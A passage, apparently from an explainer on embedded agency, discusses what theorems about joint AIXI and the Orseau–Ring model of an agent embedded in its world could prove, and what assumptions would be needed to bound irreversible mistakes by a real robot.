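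But that limit comes from finite computing power, not from embeddedness. To show that being part of the world causes error, a theorem would need to prove a lower bound on how much more an embedded agent errs than an outside agent with the same inputs and computing power.

On the other side, the most useful result would be a proof that an embedded agent learns to predict its world while choosing its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter leave this open for joint AIXI, because in their negative result an adversary chooses the actions. They would like a proof that, for the actions the agent itself takes, its predictions converge quickly in every environment AIXI considers, including those with chance events. A proof that joint AIXI's own choices lead it into the sequences it can't learn would support the pessimists, but only for that design.

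Either proof would still be about an agent that no computer can run and nothing can damage. Wyeth and Hutter mention a more extreme model by Orseau and Ring, in which the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its world, so events in that world, such as a falling anvil, could overwrite it. But the model assumes so little that Wyeth and Hutter aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence. To apply to a delivery robot, a theorem would need to assume limited memory, limited time and hardware that sometimes fails, and then bound the chance that the robot ever makes a mistake it can't undo.
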